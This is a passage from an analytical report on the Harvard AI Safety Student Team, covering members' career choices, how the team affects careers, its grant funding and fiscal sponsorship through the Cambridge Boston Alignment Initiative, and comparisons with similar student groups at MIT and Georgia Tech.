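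### Leaving before graduation

Some students have decided that AI is moving too fast for them to finish a degree. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* retells the story of Alice Blair, who entered MIT in 2023 and left because she feared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches human abilities in all areas, might kill her before she graduated. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Jurković sympathized. If AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, he said, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career". He thought AGI might be about four years away.

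Jurković, who finished at Harvard, bases his argument on that forecast, which the AI researcher Gary Marcus called extremely unlikely in the same article. The argument also assumes that a student can do nearly as much good without the degree. That may be true for someone with a research job waiting, but it is much less likely for a sophomore who has taken one reading course.

According to the 2024 review, Eddie Zhang, a Harvard computer science PhD student, was on leave at OpenAI. Taking leave is a less final choice because a student can return if the job or the forecast turns out badly. It is not a good indication of whether the work is safety research.

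### Sending talent to AI companies

Davies acknowledged in 2022 that students HAIST introduced to AI could later do research leading to harmful systems, and that speeding up the arrival of AGI would carry serious risks. His main precaution was to aim advanced training at students who had already taken an introductory course on the dangers of AI.

According to one organizer, many of the people the fall 2022 research program attracted seemed more interested in AI than in its safety. Some might change their minds, but the organizer didn't want groups to spend resources teaching machine learning to people who would go on to make AI more powerful.

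For members who do care about safety, the case for joining a company is that they can change the systems people use. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* says the team publishes research and puts promising techniques into the models OpenAI deploys. An academic who developed such a technique would have to persuade a company to adopt it.

A drawback of good safety research is that it can also make a product better. Learning from human feedback began partly as alignment research, and it helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. HAIST and MAIA held a debate in fall 2022 on whether such research does more good than harm. A company can also point to its safety staff when critics ask it to slow down, even if those staff have little say over its plans.

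Davies's present job shows that a safety researcher can influence a company without joining it, though the company decides whether to act on his team's findings. The known careers of the group's leaders don't suggest that the group mainly trains people to make AI more powerful. The students who took the machine learning training and then stopped participating are a bigger worry, because nobody has published what they did next.

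### Would they have done it anyway?

Wu is the clearest case of a changed career. In his Harvard Magazine account, he expected to go into academia until Bashkansky urged him not to settle for it. The account relies on his memory of one conversation, but it is more specific than most such stories.

Other members' careers are harder to credit to the group. Davies was worried about AI before he founded HAIST. Marks was already qualified to teach the first technical course when he organized it. The earliest members were already considering careers in alignment when they joined, so many would probably have looked for safety jobs even without the group.

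The group could still have made a difference to members who would have worked on AI safety anyway, by helping them find jobs sooner or keeping them interested through a discouraging year. It could also be worthwhile without changing many careers, if a few of the people it persuades do important work. But readers can't tell from a list of impressive employers which members chose their careers because of the group.

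AISST could easily learn more by checking back after a few years and comparing the jobs of applicants who barely got into its introductory courses with the jobs of those who narrowly missed out. The two groups would start out fairly similar, so a large gap between their later jobs would be much better evidence of the courses' effect than the employers' logos on AISST's homepage.

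## Funding, legal status and links with other AI safety groups

AISST provides free meals and has an office in Harvard Square, which few student clubs could afford. Almost all of its known funding comes from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it made the grants. The money normally goes first to CBAI, the nonprofit that supports both AISST and MAIA. CBAI can then pay for rent, food, events and administrative help.

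### A project inside another nonprofit

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) says in its profile on Manifund, a charitable funding site, that it is the fiscal sponsor of the Harvard and MIT groups. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project without charitable status of its own. American donors can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, but not gifts to an informal club, and foundations find it much simpler to pay a charity.

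Fiscal sponsorship comes in several legal forms. Under Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which owns the project's money and equipment, signs its contracts and employs any staff. Under Model C, another common form, the project is a separate legal entity and the sponsor passes money on to it as a grant.

The grant-search site Grantable, in *Fiscal Sponsorship Program*, lists CBAI as a Model A fiscal sponsor for AISST and MAIA. This is a third party's listing, but it fits how the groups present themselves. The MIT group calls CBAI its "parent organization" in *About MAIA*, and *AISST*, the Harvard group's page on a donation site, names CBAI as the group's host.

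If the listing is right, CBAI's board has the final legal say over AISST's money, even if student leaders make the day-to-day decisions. This gives the funder an organization to deal with that remains as students graduate. But if AISST and CBAI had a serious disagreement, AISST couldn't simply leave and take its funds.

Sponsorship doesn't make AISST an official Harvard club. Harvard Magazine reported in March 2024 that the university had not yet recognized the group, though its leaders hoped to gain that status soon. They may have succeeded since, but AISST's course pages don't mention it. MAIA calls itself an MIT-recognized group and has a faculty advisor, Max Tegmark. In September 2025 the Berkman Klein Center listed AISST alongside its own labs and legal clinic as a way for students to get involved. This is a useful endorsement, but the center can't grant recognition on Harvard's behalf.

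### How CBAI began

Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin, Xander Davies and Alexandra Bates founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) in 2022. Davies was running HAIST at the time, and Levin had helped him start it. In its founding announcement, CBAI argued that students could quickly start doing valuable work on AI risk. HAIST and MAIA had grown rapidly that year, and the founders thought the area now needed more offices, advanced courses, events and internships. The student organizers were overworked, and the founders, who were already working with both groups, wanted to hire full-time staff.

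The Internal Revenue Service recognized CBAI as a tax-exempt charity in November 2023, according to Holdings' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*. CBAI has since added its own paid, full-time research fellowships. A notice for a summer before 2026 offered up to 15 fellows $8,000 for two months, plus housing. *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* lists a stipend of $10,000 for nine weeks, with up to $10,000 more for computing. AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026* lists 30 places.

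In a job advertisement, *Research Manager, AI Safety*, CBAI reports that its first summer fellows published papers at leading machine learning venues, and that some joined Redwood Research or the interpretability company Goodfire. Employers tend to pick their best results for job advertisements, and CBAI doesn't say how many fellows got such jobs.

CBAI's spring fellows share workspace and guest speakers with AISST and MAIA, according to *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*, so AISST's members benefit from having these researchers nearby. CBAI and AISST may have offices in the same building. Cause IQ, a nonprofit database, lists CBAI's address as 66 Church Street, and Harvard Magazine places AISST in a room overlooking the corner of Church and Brattle Streets.

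### Seven grants

Open Philanthropy made its first grant for the group before CBAI existed, so it paid the Centre for Effective Altruism instead. Later grants went to CBAI. Several of the dates below come from Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* and Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | For Harvard alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | $250,000 | Rent and refurbish a temporary office for one year | Yes |
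| January 2023 | $284,629 | Bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge, and a student research program at Harvard and MIT | No |
| March 2023 | $387,741 | CBAI's outreach and teaching, including support for both student groups | No |
| 2023 | $151,678 | Lease an office | Yes |
| November 2023 | $550,000 | AI safety education and outreach for Harvard students | Yes |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of AISST and MAIA | No |
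| May 2025 | $140,000 | A three-day conference on artificial general intelligence | Yes |

The four Harvard grants total $1,091,678, and all seven grants total $2,934,048. The group's share lies between those figures, but it must be well below the higher one, which includes money for MAIA and for bootcamps in Berkeley.

In December 2023, a month after the $550,000 grant for Harvard, Open Philanthropy awarded $612,470 for MAIA's operating costs and office, according to Good Ventures, so it seems to have expected the two groups to cost about the same. If the groups split the October 2024 grant evenly, the Harvard total is, as a rough guess, $1.7 million, excluding any share of the two joint grants from early 2023.

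The first grant was very large for a club that had about 15 active members that summer. Open Philanthropy was paying for growth, and HAIST began running much larger courses with MAIA that fall. The last grant was mainly for a conference rather than the group's normal work. AISST members planned the conference with the Berkman Klein Center to bring together researchers, public intellectuals and policymakers. Excluding that grant, the Harvard grants total $951,678.

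That conference grant is the latest known grant to name AISST. Funding has probably continued, since AISST was still offering meals and office space to its spring 2026 participants. MAIA also reports funding from Coefficient Giving, a name the funder adopted only in late 2025.

### One source of money

Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, which draws on IRS filings, lists about $3.5 million in grants to CBAI from three organizations in 2023 and 2024. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave the most, $2.4 million. The others are the Open Philanthropy Action Fund and Good Ventures, which are connected through Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, long Open Philanthropy's main source of money.

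The community foundation's payments to CBAI exactly match Open Philanthropy's grants. The foundation paid $550,000 in 2023, the same amount as the November grant for Harvard. In 2024 it paid $1,849,420, the sum of the October 2024 joint grant, MAIA's own grant and a $66,950 workshop grant. Community foundations often manage money for other donors, so this one was probably only passing the grants along.

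CBAI's 2023 revenue was $1,497,763, according to Grantable. The listed grants account for all but $99 of that, if the office lease grant is counted in the year Open Philanthropy awarded it.

This leaves AISST vulnerable if Coefficient Giving changes its priorities, because its sponsor and its sister group would lose their funding at the same time. Dependence on a funder can also affect what an organization chooses to do. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that supports university AI safety groups, announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving and thanked the funder for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. There is no similar evidence about AISST, but a student leader who wanted to take the group in a direction the funder disliked would have few other sources of money.

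CBAI held about $1.36 million in assets at the end of 2024 and had spent about $1.11 million that year, so it could probably have survived for a while without new grants, but some of that money may already have been committed to particular programs. Small donations wouldn't replace the grants. AISST's donation page lists two donors, one of whom is Levin, a founder of CBAI.

In July 2025, Kairos took over Open Philanthropy's funding program for organizers of university AI safety groups. A student group can now apply to a different organization, which may help if Open Philanthropy turns it down. But most of the money still comes from Open Philanthropy, so this is only a partial safeguard.

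### Familiar people on both sides

Max Nadeau, HAIST's first deputy director, joined Open Philanthropy in October 2023, a month before it awarded the $550,000 grant for Harvard. Funders may judge a group too favorably when one of their own staff helped build it. But Nadeau may have had no part in the decision, since he works on technical AI safety and the grant came from a separate program for building the community that works on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's two-sentence public notice of the grant doesn't explain who made the decision or how.

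AISST has more overlap with its sponsor, CBAI. In 2024, CBAI's president was Jeyapragasan, its secretary was Levin, and its board included Sam Marks, who had organized HAIST's first technical course. Carson Ezell, AISST's policy research lead, became treasurer in June. They know the group well, which probably makes them better at supporting it. But a fiscal sponsor is also supposed to question a project's spending, which is harder to do when friends run the project.

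CBAI's tax filings offer some protection because they let outsiders see who the officers are and what they earn. CBAI reported no pay for Jeyapragasan, Levin or Marks, and $8,143 for Ezell, who worked about five hours a week. A more realistic worry than personal enrichment is that people who share friends and assumptions will fail to notice when a program isn't working.

### What AISST shares with MAIA

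The two groups share a sponsor, a funder, weekend retreats and social events. According to CAIAC, people from Boston University, Brown and Tufts came to one of the social events in April 2025.

Each group has its own leaders, members and introductory technical course. MAIA refers students who want a full policy course to AISST's policy fellowship. MAIA also hosts the CAMBRIA bootcamp with CBAI, gives its members free computing power, and hires teaching assistants to help them learn machine learning.

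AISST describes itself as a group of Harvard students, while MAIA accepts independent researchers and students from other universities if they live near Boston. This makes it hard to compare the two groups by size.

### What other universities have borrowed

In a 2022 post for the Harvard AI Safety Team, written three months after the club began, Davies suggested that groups at other universities might succeed with a similar format. BASIS later adapted AISST's policy syllabus. Ideas could also spread through CBAI's workshops for university organizers, for which Open Philanthropy awarded three grants of $38,220, $66,950 and $78,000.

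*Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* reports that many participants stopped doing the assigned reading, the same problem Davies was trying to solve. The group's organizers are considering a return to one of HAIST's favorite methods, holding longer meetings with time to read. Other organizers had recommended this, but the retrospective doesn't name them, so the advice may not have come from Harvard.

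At Georgia Tech, about 50% of technical participants and 85% of policy participants stayed to the end. HAIST and MAIA had kept 46% and 93%, respectively, in fall 2022. The similar gap at Georgia Tech makes it less likely that the Boston result was due to chance.

The comparison also doesn't show that reading during meetings keeps more people in a technical course, since Georgia Tech lost a similar share of participants without it. The comparison is weak, though, because many of Georgia Tech's groups met online and the organizers may have counted participants at different points. Reading in meetings could still improve the discussion for those who stay.

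AISST accepts "around half" of applicants, but figures from the Georgia Tech group suggest that this rate may vary a lot by semester. The Georgia Tech group accepted about 47% of applicants over the whole year, but only a third in the fall and more than three-quarters in the spring. Its organizers said they turned away several great applicants in the fall because they lacked space.

### Comparing groups by size and output

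The latest figures from MAIA, Georgia Tech and AISST cover different things:

| Group | Members | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| AISST | About 95, by spring 2025 | Over 24 papers and governance works in summer 2024 |
| MAIA | Over 300 active in 2026 | 43 papers by members and alumni, with no period given |
| Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative | 50 to 100 active in 2025–26 | 13 papers at top conferences in two years |

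These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the groups, because each group counts differently. MAIA's membership figure is three times AISST's, but MAIA admits people from outside its university and doesn't define "active". Its online chat community is larger, at over 1,300 people. The publication counts are even less comparable, because AISST included policy works and papers by postdocs, MAIA includes alumni, and Georgia Tech counts only papers at top conferences.

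Georgia Tech's group gives more information about its members' careers than AISST does. It reports that more than 15 members found paid fellowships or full-time jobs in AI safety during the year. Separate totals for fellowships and jobs would be more useful, because a summer fellowship is a much smaller commitment than a permanent job.

### Help for newer groups

Most student groups start with far less money than HAIST had. Kairos, a nonprofit, gives a new group $500 through its Pathfinder program, then more once the organizers have drafted a budget with an experienced mentor. If the group has no legal entity, another nonprofit, BERI, acts as its fiscal sponsor. Organizers pay for food and rooms with a card that has a spending limit, so they don't have to take grant money into their own bank accounts.

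The Centre for Effective Altruism used to provide some of this help. It explained in *CEA seeks co-founder for AI safety group support spin-off* that AI safety groups had mostly copied effective altruism groups' methods, some of which didn't transfer well. Kairos began work in mid-2024, and Pathfinder has since grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100.

The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, found in 2026 that only 37 of the top 100 US universities had an AI safety student group. Its founders call AISST, MAIA and BASIS some of the field's "strongest talent pipelines", though they have a reason to praise these groups because they are trying to persuade students to start similar ones. Boston College and Northeastern are among the initiative's priority schools. Until students there start their own groups, AISST and MAIA may be the easiest for them to join.
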